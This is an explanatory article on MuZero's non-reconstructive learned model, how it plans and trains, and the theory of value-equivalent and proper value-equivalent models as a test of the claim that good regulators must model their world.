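# Value-equivalent models in MuZero-style agents and the claim that good regulators must model their world

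## What is a world model, and why does MuZero test the claim that agents need one?

MuZero is a game-playing program that the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2019. It plays Go, chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and 57 Atari video games, and it starts without the rules of any of them. It learns a model of each game from its own play and chooses moves by using that model to search through possible futures. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) explains that the model is trained only to predict three quantities: the reward for a move, the value of the position that follows, and the move to play. Unusually, the training does not push the model to reproduce the next board or video frame.

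MuZero's design bears on a much older claim from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and organisms. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) argued that whatever controls a system well must be a model of it. They meant this to cover both airports and brains. MuZero controls its games extremely well, but whether it has a model of them depends on what counts as a model. The clearest vocabulary for that question comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act from the rewards its actions bring.

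### States, rewards and values

Reinforcement learning usually describes an agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) defines the process by five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each transition, a transition rule p(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ, so later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the present state and action.

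Take a machine that is either working or faulty. At each step its operator can run it or repair it, and γ is 0.5.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| working | run | 4 | working or faulty, probability 0.5 each |
| working | repair | −1 | working |
| faulty | run | 0 | faulty |
| faulty | repair | −1 | working |

A policy assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. Suppose the operator runs the machine when it works and repairs it when it is faulty. The value of a state under this policy is the total discounted reward the operator can expect from there on. The working state has value 6 and the faulty state has value 2. These values are consistent with each other, since running earns 4 now plus half the average of 6 and 2, which makes 6, and repairing costs 1 now but leads to half of 6, which makes 2.

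The Bellman operator is the rule behind that check. Give it a policy and any guess v at the value of each state, and for each state it returns the expected reward of the next step plus γ times the guessed value of wherever that step leads:

T v(s) = expected value of [ r(s, a) + γ · v(s′) ]

If we initially guess that both states are worth 0, the operator returns 4 for working and −1 for faulty. Applying it repeatedly then gives 4.75 and 1, then 5.44 and 1.38, with the values approaching 6 and 2. Grimm and colleagues cite the general fact that repeated application converges to the policy's true values from any starting guess. The true values also show that the policy takes the better action in each state. Repairing a working machine would be worth −1 + 3 = 2, compared with 6 for running it, and running a faulty one would be worth 1, compared with 2 for repairing it.

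Real agents seldom receive the true state. The operator might have only a camera trained on the machine, and a single frame might not show whether a bearing has cracked. The agent has a history of observations and actions, which a neural network usually compresses into a latent state, a vector of numbers that encodes the agent's situation. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, warns against confusing this vector with the true state, which belongs to the environment and need not correspond one-to-one with the agent's latent state.

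### Agents with and without a model

In reinforcement learning, a model is a stand-in for the environment. Grimm and colleagues define it as a reward function and a transition rule, because these two, with the discount, are enough to compute the Bellman operator for any policy. A model-based agent learns approximations of both and uses them to compute its values or plans, whereas a model-free agent learns values or a policy directly from experience.

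In the machine example, a model-free agent could finish training with just four numbers, one for each action in each state: 6 for running and 2 for repairing the working machine, and 1 for running and 2 for repairing the faulty one. Choosing the action with the larger number in each state gives perfect behaviour, but the agent doesn't store the one-in-two chance of a fault. The model-based agent does. If repairs became three times as expensive, it could recompute its values at once, while the model-free agent would have to relearn its four numbers from new experience.

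Schrittwieser and colleagues describe the model-free agents that preceded MuZero as the most successful on Atari but far from the best in chess and Go, which require precise lookahead. The programs that dominated those board games planned with a perfect simulator. MuZero matched AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that was given the rules, in chess, shogi and Go. On Atari, it outscored R2D2, the best model-free agent of the time, in 42 of 57 games, after 20 billion frames of play to R2D2's 37.5 billion. MuZero is model-based, since it plans over imagined steps, but it is harder to say what kind of model it plans with.

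### What a learned model can predict

The most literal kind of model predicts the next observation, and *λ-models* (2023) calls it an observation-space model. For the operator's camera, such a model would have to produce the next frame, including the clock on the wall behind the machine and the shadow of anyone walking past. A perfect one would support any decision that depends on what the camera can show, but most of the work would go into predicting details like the clock and the shadows. Schrittwieser and colleagues judged pixel-level planning to be computationally infeasible in large problems. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) formalises the requirement by asking whether the probabilities of the next observation can be computed from a representation, and notes that optimal behaviour does not require a representation to meet this condition.

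Another kind of world model predicts the next latent state. An encoder turns the history into a vector, and a dynamics function turns that vector and an action into the next vector. The agent can imagine several steps ahead by applying the dynamics function repeatedly, which is called unrolling. Something must also keep the vector informative, because, as Zhu points out, an encoder that maps every history to the same constant makes the next latent state perfectly predictable but useless. Some systems, such as PlaNet and Dreamer, prevent this with a decoder that must reconstruct the observation from the vector. Others, such as LeWorldModel, skip the reconstruction and instead constrain how the vectors spread out.

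A third possibility is to check the model only on quantities that matter for choosing actions. The survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes such models as predicting a future value or action instead of a future state, and names MuZero as a successful example. MuZero also unrolls latent states, but training compares only its predicted rewards, values and policies with anything outside the model. Its learned model is non-reconstructive, meaning that it has no training signal for predicting or rebuilding observations.

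The machine example shows how much such a model can differ from the real environment. Running the working machine leads with equal odds to a state worth 6 or a state worth 2, for an average of 4. A non-reconstructive model may send that action to a single latent state with a predicted value of 4, even though no real state of the machine has that value. The model still gives exactly the right value for running, because the immediate reward of 4 plus half of the predicted 4 is 6. A model restricted to the two real states would have to learn the correct chance of a fault to get this value right, because only even odds average 6 and 2 to 4.

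Merging the states causes a problem one step later, when an agent planning from the merged latent state has to choose a single action for a machine that might be working or faulty. Its best choice is to run the machine, which is worth 3.5 on average, whereas an operator who looks first and then chooses gets 4. A model can be right about the values of one policy and still mislead a planner that uses it to compare other policies.

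One reason to accept that risk is that a model that predicts the environment more accurately often does not earn more reward. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys 46 papers that respond to this finding. The usual training objective weights all prediction errors equally, but some errors reduce reward more than others. Accuracy can still help, and the survey also gives a bound under which the error in evaluating a policy shrinks as the model's error shrinks, provided the policy stays close to the one that collected the data. But when the network is too small, or the environment too complicated, for the model's error to come near zero, it matters which errors remain.

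Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, arranges existing systems along a spectrum by what their latent states have to preserve. Pixel-reconstructing systems are near one end. MuZero is near the other, grouped as "value-equivalent" with the later systems EfficientZero and TD-MPC2. Kim argues that a latent state should be judged by whether it preserves what its task requires, not by how much it preserves. Zhu's related standard, control sufficiency, is met if an agent that sees only the latent state can do as well as one that sees the entire history. That standard allows a latent state to omit details that don't matter for control, such as a clock on the wall. But we can't determine from the standard which other features a trained network has dropped.

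### Which of these is a world model?

Definitions of "world model" vary. Zhu counts any learned representation that captures some aspect of an environment's structure, state or dynamics and helps with understanding, prediction or decisions. Kim's definition is narrower, requiring a latent state that summarises the world beyond the current observation, changes over time in a predictive way, and responds to the agent's actions. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses the strictest definition, an approximation of the transition rule itself with a limit on the error in each probability. MuZero's model meets Zhu's definition and Kim's. Whether it meets the strictest one is an open question. The merged latent state in the machine example would not, because by itself it gives no probability of a fault.

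A world model, in the broad sense, is whatever in an agent predicts how the environment responds to actions. A full model predicts every state transition. MuZero has a world model by design, but that design neither guarantees a full model nor rules one out. It might learn a full model of Go, for example, because encoding the whole board could help it predict the winner.

### The good regulator claim and three possible verdicts

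Conant and Ashby considered a regulator that acts on a system to keep the outcomes as predictable as possible. They proved that the simplest of the best such regulators chooses its actions as a function of the system's state. They called that function a model of the system and concluded that good control requires making a model, which had been considered optional. They also concluded that the living brain must learn by forming models of its environment.

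People who build agents have long disputed this conclusion. Richens and colleagues trace the opposing view to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who proposed in "Intelligence without representation" that the world is its own best model and that an agent can act well by responding to it directly. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) points out that the classical results of reinforcement learning show how an optimal controller can be built on a model, but leave open whether it must be. An agent that plays at a superhuman level with a non-reconstructive model is a useful test case. It cannot prove that every good agent needs a model, since it is one design among many. It could refute the stronger claim that good control requires a model of the system in all its detail, if its latent states turned out to lack that detail.

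MuZero satisfies the claim if it counts as a model in the theorem's sense, which requires only a function from states to actions. The machine's operator, who always runs a working machine and always repairs a faulty one, has such a function, and so does the model-free agent with its four numbers. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects that the underlying definition of an internal model is so permissive that it covers systems that use none. Richens and colleagues note that the function could even assign the same action to every state. Satisfying the claim in this way may therefore reveal very little about an agent.

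MuZero weakens the claim if good control turns out to need only a more limited model than "a model of that system" suggests. The phrase suggests a replica whose parts correspond to the parts of the original. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, calls the claim false if making a model means reconstructing a system's variables and structure, which is what people usually mean by it. If an agent needs only correct rewards, values and policies, a more modest claim would still hold, that a good regulator must be right about whatever its decisions depend on. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, loosen the idea differently, by counting a model that an outside observer can attribute to the agent, whether or not its designers put one there.

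Conant and Ashby's theorem may not apply to MuZero. Their regulator minimises the entropy of outcomes, a measure of how unpredictable they are, while MuZero maximises reward. Their result concerns the simplest of the optimal regulators, and a large neural network trained on a finite number of games is unlikely to be optimal and has no reason to be simple. Wentworth adds that the proof assumes the regulator knows the system's state perfectly. A Go board is in full view, so that condition excludes MuZero less clearly in Go than in video games, where one screen can leave much hidden. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) says that the theorem's premises are highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings and that the theorem is of little immediate use for neural networks.

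More than one of these verdicts can be right, because they use "model" in different senses. MuZero might satisfy the claim in the theorem's thin sense and weaken it in the ordinary sense, and a critic could add that the proof never applied to MuZero. Evidence about trained agents bears mainly on the ordinary sense. If MuZero's latent states recorded the whole position even though training didn't require it, its success would be poor evidence that a less complete model is enough.

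## How does MuZero plan with a model that is never trained to predict observations?

The information MuZero's latent states must record depends on how the program uses them and which errors its training penalises. MuZero consists of three neural networks, trained together, and a search procedure that uses them many times before each move.

### The three functions

The representation function, h, converts the agent's recent history into a latent state, s⁰. In Go, its input is the last eight board positions. In chess, it is the last 100, to predict draws correctly. On Atari, it is the last 32 screens and the 32 actions that led to them, because an action may have no visible effect on the screen. The Atari input is about 1.2 million numbers, which h reduces to 9,216.

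The dynamics function, g, takes a latent state and a candidate action, and returns a predicted reward and the next latent state:

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

Here k counts imagined steps, so s³ is the latent state after three imagined actions. Because g returns a latent state of the same form as the one it takes in, MuZero can unroll g for any number of steps. In the original program g is deterministic, so it returns a single next latent state even where the real environment could move to any of several states, as with the machine that may or may not develop a fault. In such environments the training loss is biased.

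The prediction function, f, takes a latent state and returns a policy prior and a value:

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The policy prior assigns a probability to each action. None of MuZero's three functions turns a latent state back into a board or a screen, so MuZero can search many moves ahead in Go without reconstructing the board positions it expects.

### Searching through latent states

MuZero chooses each move by Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible futures one node at a time. Each node holds a latent state, and each branch stands for an action. The root holds s⁰, the encoding of the current position. MuZero runs 800 rounds of search, called simulations, before each move in a board game and 50 in Atari games.

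A simulation begins with selection. Starting at the root, the search follows the highest-scoring action at each node until it takes a branch that it has not explored before. The score of action a at latent state s is

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(visits to all actions at s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average value that earlier simulations found after taking the action, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. P is the probability that the policy prior gives the action, and N is the number of times the search has already taken it from this node. The factor c starts at 1.25 and grows to about 1.29 after 800 visits.

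Suppose the prior gives move A a probability of 0.8 and move B a probability of 0.1, while the search has found an average value of 0.5 for A and 0.6 for B. After eight visits to A and one to B, A scores 0.83 and B scores 0.79, so the search tries A again. If the averages stay the same, two more visits to A lower its score to 0.80 and raise B's to 0.81, and the search switches to B. The prior determines where the search goes first, and the values it finds gradually outweigh the prior.

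In the next step, expansion, the search applies g once to get the reward and latent state at the end of the new branch, then applies f once to get the policy prior and value there. MuZero uses this learned value, whereas older forms of Monte Carlo tree search estimated a new node's value by playing random moves from it.

The simulation ends with a backup. For each branch on the path, the search adds the predicted rewards from that branch onward to the value of the new node, discounting each by its distance from the branch, and averages the total into the branch's Q.

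After the last simulation, MuZero samples its real move with probabilities based on how often the search took each action from the root. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this behaviour policy, which collects the training data, from the policy prior, which the network outputs directly. In Go, a player can have up to 361 points to choose from, and 800 simulations cannot cover every pair of moves, so the prior largely determines which continuations the search examines.

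MuZero's model lacks some rules that a full model of a board game would include. At the root of the search tree, MuZero can query the environment for the legal moves and exclude the others. Deeper in the tree it excludes nothing, so the dynamics function g will accept an illegal move and return a latent state for a position that cannot arise. Schrittwieser and colleagues say this works because the network quickly learns not to predict actions that never occur in its training games. The policy prior therefore keeps the search away from illegal moves, since g is never trained on them.

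The search can also continue past the end of a game. Training treats a finished game as a state that never changes, so the network should keep predicting the same value however many moves the search adds after checkmate.

### The loss and its targets

MuZero trains on recordings of its own games. It picks a position at real time t, encodes the history up to that point with h, and unrolls g for K = 5 steps along the actions it really took. It then compares its predictions at each step with targets from the matching point in the recording:

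loss = Σₖ [ lʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + lᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + lᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ) ] + a penalty on large network weights

The sum runs from k = 0 to K, and lʳ, lᵛ and lᵖ measure the errors in reward, value and policy.

| Prediction | Target | Source of the target |
|---|---|---|
| reward rᵏ | uₜ₊ₖ | the reward that the environment paid |
| policy pᵏ | πₜ₊ₖ | the share of visits that each action received in the search at time t + k |
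| value vᵏ | zₜ₊ₖ | in board games, the final result; on Atari, the next ten rewards plus a value from a later search |

The policy target trains the network to imitate its own search. The search usually selects better actions than the prior that guided it, so training improves the prior, which in turn improves later searches. Board games need no reward term because the only reward is the final result, which the value target already includes.

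The Atari value target is called an n-step return, and for time t it is

zₜ = uₜ₊₁ + γ uₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹ uₜ₊ₙ + γⁿ νₜ₊ₙ

where ν is the value that the search estimated n steps later. Using an estimate to stand in for the rest of the future is called bootstrapping. Take n = 2 and a discount of 0.9. If the next two rewards were 0 and 1, and the search two steps later estimated a value of 2, the target is 0 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 2 = 2.52. Of that, 0.9 comes from a reward that the environment paid and 1.62 from the program's own estimate.

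On Atari, the value target uses the search's estimate from 10 steps ahead with a discount of 0.997 per step, so that estimate keeps 97% of its full weight. The search also supplies the policy target, and it runs inside the learned model, so the reward is the only Atari target that comes entirely from the environment. Jinke He and colleagues note that a simplified version of MuZero's loss bounds a model's value-equivalence error, which connects MuZero to the theory of what a value-equivalent model must get right.

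### What shapes the latent state

Training adjusts each network weight according to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. Apart from a penalty on large weights, the only parts of the basic loss that affect how h encodes a latent state are the errors in predicted policy, value and reward. Policy and value errors at the starting position pass back through f into h. Errors at imagined step k, which include reward errors from the first step onward, pass back through k applications of g. MuZero halves the gradient each time it passes back through g, so the gradient from an error at the fifth step is halved five times before it reaches h.

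The recording also contains the observations that followed time t, but the loss never compares the model's output with them. They influence training only through the targets, because the search at time t + k started from the encoding of what the agent had observed by then. Suppose MuZero encodes a position and applies its model to the next three recorded moves, arriving at s³. h can also encode the position that the game actually reached after those moves, but the basic loss doesn't push s³ towards that encoding. f has to give roughly the right policy and value for both vectors, so they need to agree in what f computes from them, but they can otherwise be completely different.

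*Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version of this problem in a much simpler setting, a linear system with random noise whose controller must keep a quadratic cost low. In its formulation, the cost that the model predicts over the next few steps depends on the squared length of the latent vector. The vectors (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have squared length 25, so the encoder could produce one and the dynamics function the other for the same situation, and the predicted cost would be the same. The mismatch would cause a problem at the next step, when the dynamics function had to start from a vector with the wrong orientation.

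Tian and colleagues' algorithm fixes this by fitting a matrix that maps the predicted vectors onto the encodings of the real later history. They proved that, with this step, a MuZero-style learner finds a controller whose excess cost shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T, where T is the amount of data. The result is substantial because the learner never reconstructs an observation. But linear systems are much simpler than Atari games, and the algorithm also simplifies MuZero by collecting data with random actions and leaving out policy prediction.

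MuZero has no alignment matrix, but Tian and colleagues observe that it avoids the problem by predicting several steps ahead, because a vector with the wrong orientation would cause wrong predictions later. This argument doesn't rule out differences between s³ and the real encoding that never affect a reward, value or policy, because they would leave the loss unchanged.

### AlphaZero, Dreamer and the 2019 results

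AlphaZero uses almost the same search, and as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, the main difference is where the search model comes from. AlphaZero uses the rules of the game to compute the position after each move, exclude illegal moves at every node, and stop at the end of the game and score the result. MuZero uses its learned functions for all of these, so its search can be wrong about which position a move leads to. AlphaZero's search can misjudge a position but can't make this error, because each node in its tree is a real board position.

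In 2019, MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero's strength in Go with a smaller network. Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested how each program improved with longer searches. MuZero had trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds per move, but with up to 10 seconds per move it still matched an AlphaZero that searched with the perfect simulator. The errors in its learned model therefore did not accumulate enough to spoil searches a hundred times longer than those in training.

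The Atari results are weaker evidence for the value of planning. MuZero's median score across the 57 games was 2,041% on a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%, compared with 1,921% for R2D2. But the benefit of a longer search levelled off at around 100 simulations, which Schrittwieser and colleagues tentatively attributed to a less accurate model. MuZero also played well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy prior, so by the end of training the network had apparently learned much of what the search could add. It failed at some games, scoring 0 in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the human tester scored about 4,750.

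Search mattered during training. In Ms. Pac-Man, Schrittwieser and colleagues kept the network size and amount of training the same but replaced MuZero's objective with a standard model-free one and removed the search. This agent learned more slowly and finished with a much lower score. They suggest that search provides a stronger learning signal than the noisy targets model-free methods use. Because the experiment changed both the objective and the search, it cannot show how much of the gap was due to the learned model.

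Dreamer-type agents also unroll a latent state, but they train it with a decoder that reconstructs the observation. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) describes a general design in which a recurrent state accumulates history and a latent dynamics model samples from several possible next states. The decoder is trained jointly with the rest of the model, and gradients from its reconstruction error flow into the latent state. This gives the network a lot to learn from at every step, even when rewards are rare, though some of it is irrelevant to the task. Dreamer also trains its policy on imagined sequences, whereas MuZero runs a new search before every move.

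### Losses that later agents added

Rewards, values and policies provided little information when the agent had little experience to learn from. MuZero Reanalyze, a variant published with the original, got more from its data by rerunning the search on old positions with the latest networks to produce fresh training targets. It reached a median score of 731% with 200 million frames per game, compared with 431% for the best model-free agent given the same amount. That is still about 925 hours of play per game.

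In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) gave their agents two hours of play in each of 26 games, and ordinary MuZero did badly, with a median of about 23%. They argued that rewards are single numbers and often zero, that value targets are noisy, and that even together with the policy targets these signals are too weak to train the dynamics function. Their agent, EfficientZero, adds a consistency loss. At each of five unrolled steps, this loss trains the predicted latent state to match h's encoding of the real observation, which MuZero's loss does not do. No gradient passes through that encoding, so the loss pulls the prediction towards the encoding and not the other way round.

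EfficientZero reached a median of 109% and a mean of 194%. When Ye and colleagues removed the consistency loss and kept their two other changes to MuZero, the median fell to 34% and the mean to 88%. Removing either of the other changes instead left the mean near 150%. They also found that without the consistency loss, a decoder fitted after training could redraw the screen from an encoded latent state but not from an unrolled one.

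The loss does not always help. *LightZero* (2023), a benchmark of agents that use this kind of search, trained MuZero on tic-tac-toe with and without the loss and found that the loss slowed early learning under one choice of optimiser. Successive tic-tac-toe boards differ in only one square, so matching them may be a poor use of training. Ye and colleagues cite earlier work with mixed results in two small environments, and they claim a large benefit only when observations are high-dimensional and data is limited.

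An agent trained with a consistency loss doesn't cleanly test whether rewards, values and policies are enough. The loss doesn't require the model to predict pixels, but it makes the latent state predict an encoding of the next observation, which can carry details that don't affect any decision. If the agent's latent states recorded the whole screen, the consistency loss might be the reason. Training a decoder alongside MuZero would make the test even less clean, because it would directly train the network to store the screen. Ye and colleagues fitted their decoder after training, when the networks were fixed, so it couldn't change what the latent states held. Kim groups EfficientZero with MuZero, but the two agents provide different kinds of evidence about whether good regulators must model their world.

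*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) added a loss that trains MuZero's model to predict the values of the agent's past policies as well as its current one. Because the extra targets are also values, they add no information about observations beyond what bears on reward. The change improved final performance across the Atari games, though the evidence was modest (p = 0.044).

Other successors changed different parts of MuZero. *Agents Explore the Environment Beyond Good Actions to Improve Their Model* (2023) lists Sampled MuZero, which searches over a sample of actions when there are too many to consider, and Stochastic MuZero, which allows an action to have more than one possible outcome. *TransZero* (2025) still searches through latent states but uses transformer networks to expand many nodes of the search tree in parallel.

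COMET, the agent in *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), divides the latent state into slots meant to represent separate objects. Like MuZero, it trains by unrolling its model and predicting rewards, policies and values, but its loss has a fourth term for predicting the next state. So if COMET's slots tracked the objects on the screen, that would be weak evidence of what the other three terms can do alone.

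## What must a model get right to be value equivalent?

MuZero's basic loss penalises only errors in predicted rewards, values and policies. Many different models could avoid these errors, including some that describe an environment very unlike the real one. Grimm and colleagues defined this requirement precisely in 2020 and worked out which models meet it.

### Equivalence for a set of policies and functions

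Their definition uses functions that assign a number to every state, as a guess about values does. Choose a set of policies and a set of functions. Each policy has a Bellman operator T in the real environment, and a corresponding operator T̃ that uses the model's rewards and transition probabilities instead. The model is value equivalent (VE) to the environment for those two sets if

T v = T̃ v, for every policy in the first set and every function v in the second

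A planner that uses only those policies and functions computes the same values with the model as with the environment. Grimm and colleagues argue that differences between models that don't affect these values should not count.

The machine from earlier shows how loose the test can be. Running it when it works gives a reward of 4 and breaks it half the time, repairing it gives a reward of −1, and γ is 0.5. The policy of running a working machine and repairing a faulty one has value 6 when the machine works and 2 when it is faulty. Suppose a model is correct except that running a working machine gives a reward of 5 and always breaks it. Applying this model's operator for the same policy to the function (6, 2) gives 5 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 for working and −1 + 0.5 × 6 = 2 for faulty, the same as the environment's operator. The model is therefore VE for this policy and this function, because its errors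 in the reward and the chance of a fault cancel.

They don't cancel for other functions. The environment's operator returns 4 for the working state when applied to (0, 0), and the model's returns 5, so adding that function to the set excludes the model. MuZero's reward term would also exclude the model.

### Adding policies and functions

Each policy or function we add to the sets adds an equation the model must satisfy, so the class of equivalent models either shrinks or stays the same. The true model satisfies all the equations, whichever sets we choose.

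If a model must be value equivalent for all policies and all functions, only the true model qualifies. Take a policy that chooses action a in state s, and a function that is 1 in a single state s′ and 0 everywhere else. At s, the Bellman operator returns r(s, a) + γ · p(s′ | s, a) for this function and r(s, a) for the function that is 0 everywhere. As long as γ is above 0, subtracting the second result from the first and dividing by γ gives the probability of moving to s′. Two models that give the same results for all such policies and functions therefore have the same rewards and transition probabilities. If the available models don't include the true one, perhaps because the network is too small, none of them can meet this requirement.

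Much smaller sets of policies and functions have the same effect. If a model has the right rewards and is VE for two functions, it is also VE for any weighted sum of them, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. As many functions as there are states are therefore enough, provided that every other function is a weighted sum of them. One policy per action is also enough, each always taking its own action, because any policy is a mixture of actions in each state. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) restates the collapse to a single model under conditions like these.

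Grimm and colleagues state the result about weighted sums without the condition about rewards, but the result can fail without it. The machine that gives a reward of 5 and always breaks matches the environment on (6, 2) but not on (0, 0), which is zero times (6, 2). This gap does not affect their count of how fast the class shrinks, because they assume there that the rewards are known.

Suppose an environment has three states and two actions, and we know the rewards. Each of the six state-action pairs has three transition probabilities that sum to one, so two of them are free. The transition model therefore has 12 free dimensions.

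Now suppose the model must be VE for the function v = (0, 1, 2) and both actions. If one pair's true probabilities are (0.5, 0, 0.5), the expected value of v is 1. Any probabilities of the form (t, 1 − 2t, t) also give 1, including (0, 1, 0), which moves to the middle state with certainty. One number, t, is still free. The same happens in each of the six pairs, so at most 6 dimensions remain. Adding the function w = (0, 1, 0), whose expected value is the probability of the middle state, fixes t as well, so the class contains only the true transitions.

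The figure of 6 is an upper limit because probabilities can't be negative. If the true transition leads with certainty to the state worth 2, no other probabilities give an expected value of 2, so v alone determines the transition probabilities for that pair.

The added function must also place a new constraint on the model. The function (1, 2, 3) would not, because it is just v plus 1. Probabilities sum to one, so a constant has the same expected value under every model.

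Proposition 2 of Grimm and colleagues gives a general bound on the number of free dimensions:

S × (S × A − m × k)

S is the number of states, A the number of actions, m the number of independent policies and k the number of independent functions. In this example the bound is 3 × (6 − 2k).

| Functions enforced for both actions | Free dimensions, at most | Bound if k leaves out the constant | Bound if k includes the constant |
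|---|---|---|---|
| none | 12 | 18 | 12 |
| v | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| v and w | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The bound is correct but loose if k excludes the constant function. The proof treats all 18 transition probabilities as free numbers, although they must sum to one for each state-action pair. Adding the constant function to the set accounts for this constraint without ruling out any transition rules, since they all satisfy it already.

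Policies and functions multiply in this bound, so having many of one can't make up for having too few of the other. Suppose the only policy in the set always takes the first action. Even if we enforce every possible function, the model can predict anything about the second action, and 6 of the 12 dimensions remain free.

### When a few functions are enough

Go and Atari games have far too many states to enforce one function for each. Doing so would also defeat the purpose of value equivalence, because the model would have to be complete. Value equivalence is useful when a planner needs only a few functions.

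Grimm and colleagues construct an environment with three states. Every move into state 1 gives a reward of 1. States 2 and 3 always lead back to state 1, and the two actions differ only in where they lead from state 1. States 2 and 3 therefore have the same value under every policy. If a planner starts from a function that assigns them equal values, every Bellman operator preserves this equality. So a model whose Bellman operators match the environment's on such functions leads the planner to the same solution as the environment would.

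If the model is right about one function, (1, 0, 0), for both actions, it is right about all of them. This fixes each action's chance of staying in state 1, but not how the remaining probability divides between states 2 and 3. Only 2 of the 12 dimensions stay free, fewer than the general limit of 6, because states 2 and 3 always lead to state 1.

The same environment also shows why someone might train a model this way. Suppose the model is too simple to represent the truth and has to give equal probabilities to staying in state 1 and moving from state 1 to state 3. Maximum likelihood, the standard training method, chooses the model that makes the observed transitions most probable. The alternative is to choose the model that minimises the VE error on (1, 0, 0). Both models get action b exactly right, which leads from state 1 back to state 1 with probability 0.4, to state 2 with 0.2 and to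 state 3 with 0.4, but they differ on action a.

| Where action a leads from state 1 | Environment | Maximum likelihood | VE |
|---|---|---|---|
| to state 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| to state 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| to state 3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Landing in state 1 gives a reward, so action a is better. A planner using the maximum-likelihood model would choose b, because that model assigns 0.4 to b and 0.3 to a, while a planner using the VE model would choose a. Yet the VE model predicts that a leads to state 3 half the time and never to state 2. In reality, a never leads to state 3 and leads 40% of the time to state 2.

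Grimm and colleagues then tested the idea on two small grid games and on balancing a pole on a cart, with limits on the model's complexity. The VE models led to better policies than the maximum-likelihood models, especially under the tightest limits. In some experiments, the functions were the true value functions of random policies, which a learning agent would not have. But VE models also did better when the functions were sampled from those the agent's own value function could represent.

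Suppose an agent groups states into clusters and gives every state in a cluster the same value. It will compute the same values from any two models that differ only in how they distribute probability within a cluster. More generally, a model that is value equivalent for the functions and policies the agent can represent will serve it as well as the true model.

### Being right only in the long run

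The same four researchers, with Gregory Farquhar, loosened the definition in *Proper Value Equivalence*. A model is order-k value equivalent if k applications of its Bellman operator give the same result as k applications of the environment's:

Tᵏ v = T̃ᵏ v

The 2020 definition is the case k = 1. With a larger k, a model can be wrong about individual steps as long as the errors cancel after k steps.

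The proofs use an environment whose states form a ring. The smallest version alternates between states A and B, with one action and γ = 0.5. Suppose the reward is 3 for leaving A and 0 for leaving B. Now take a model that always stays in its current state, with a reward of 2 per step in A and 1 per step in B. Applying the Bellman operator once to a function v gives 3 + 0.5 v(B) for state A in the environment, but 2 + 0.5 v(A) in the model. Applying it twice gives 3 + 0.25 v(A) for state A and 1.5 + 0.25 v(B) for state B in both. The model is therefore order-2 equivalent for every function, although it gets every transition wrong.

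As k grows, the starting function matters less, because repeatedly applying the Bellman operator converges to the policy's true values. In the limit, the model only has to assign each policy in the set its true value function. This is called proper value equivalence (PVE), and it doesn't involve choosing a set of functions, because the policies determine them. The ring and the motionless model both give A the value 4 and B the value 2, so the motionless model is PVE.

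We can check the requirement without solving the model for every policy. Let V be a policy's true value function and T̃ the model's operator for that policy. For any k ≥ 1, the model is PVE for the policy exactly when T̃ᵏV = V. If V is the model's own value function for the policy, T̃ leaves V unchanged. Conversely, if k applications of T̃ leave V unchanged, so do 2k, 3k and so on, and these converge to the model's own value function, which must therefore be V. The distance between V and T̃ᵏV can then serve as a training loss.

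PVE tests each policy's operator only on that policy's own value function. Order-1 equivalence on the same set of value functions is stricter, because it also tests each policy's operator on every other policy's value function. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies PVE as the variant that fits MuZero's training objective most directly.

### How many models remain when every policy counts

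The ring has only one action, so it has only one policy, and the motionless model is proper value equivalent (PVE) for the set of all policies. The main difference from order-1 equivalence is that a PVE class can contain several models even when it covers all policies, while order-1 equivalence leaves only the true model once it must hold for all policies and all functions.

*Proper Value Equivalence* gives a more natural source of extra models. Suppose each state is a pair (x, y), and the value of every policy in the set depends only on x. A model can then predict x correctly and set y to the same fixed number after every step without changing any value. There is one such model for each possible y, and the proper value-equivalent class is strictly larger than the order-1 class for the same policies and all functions. Order-1 equivalence excludes these models because some of the functions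 depend on y, such as one that is 0 when y has the model's fixed number and 1 otherwise.

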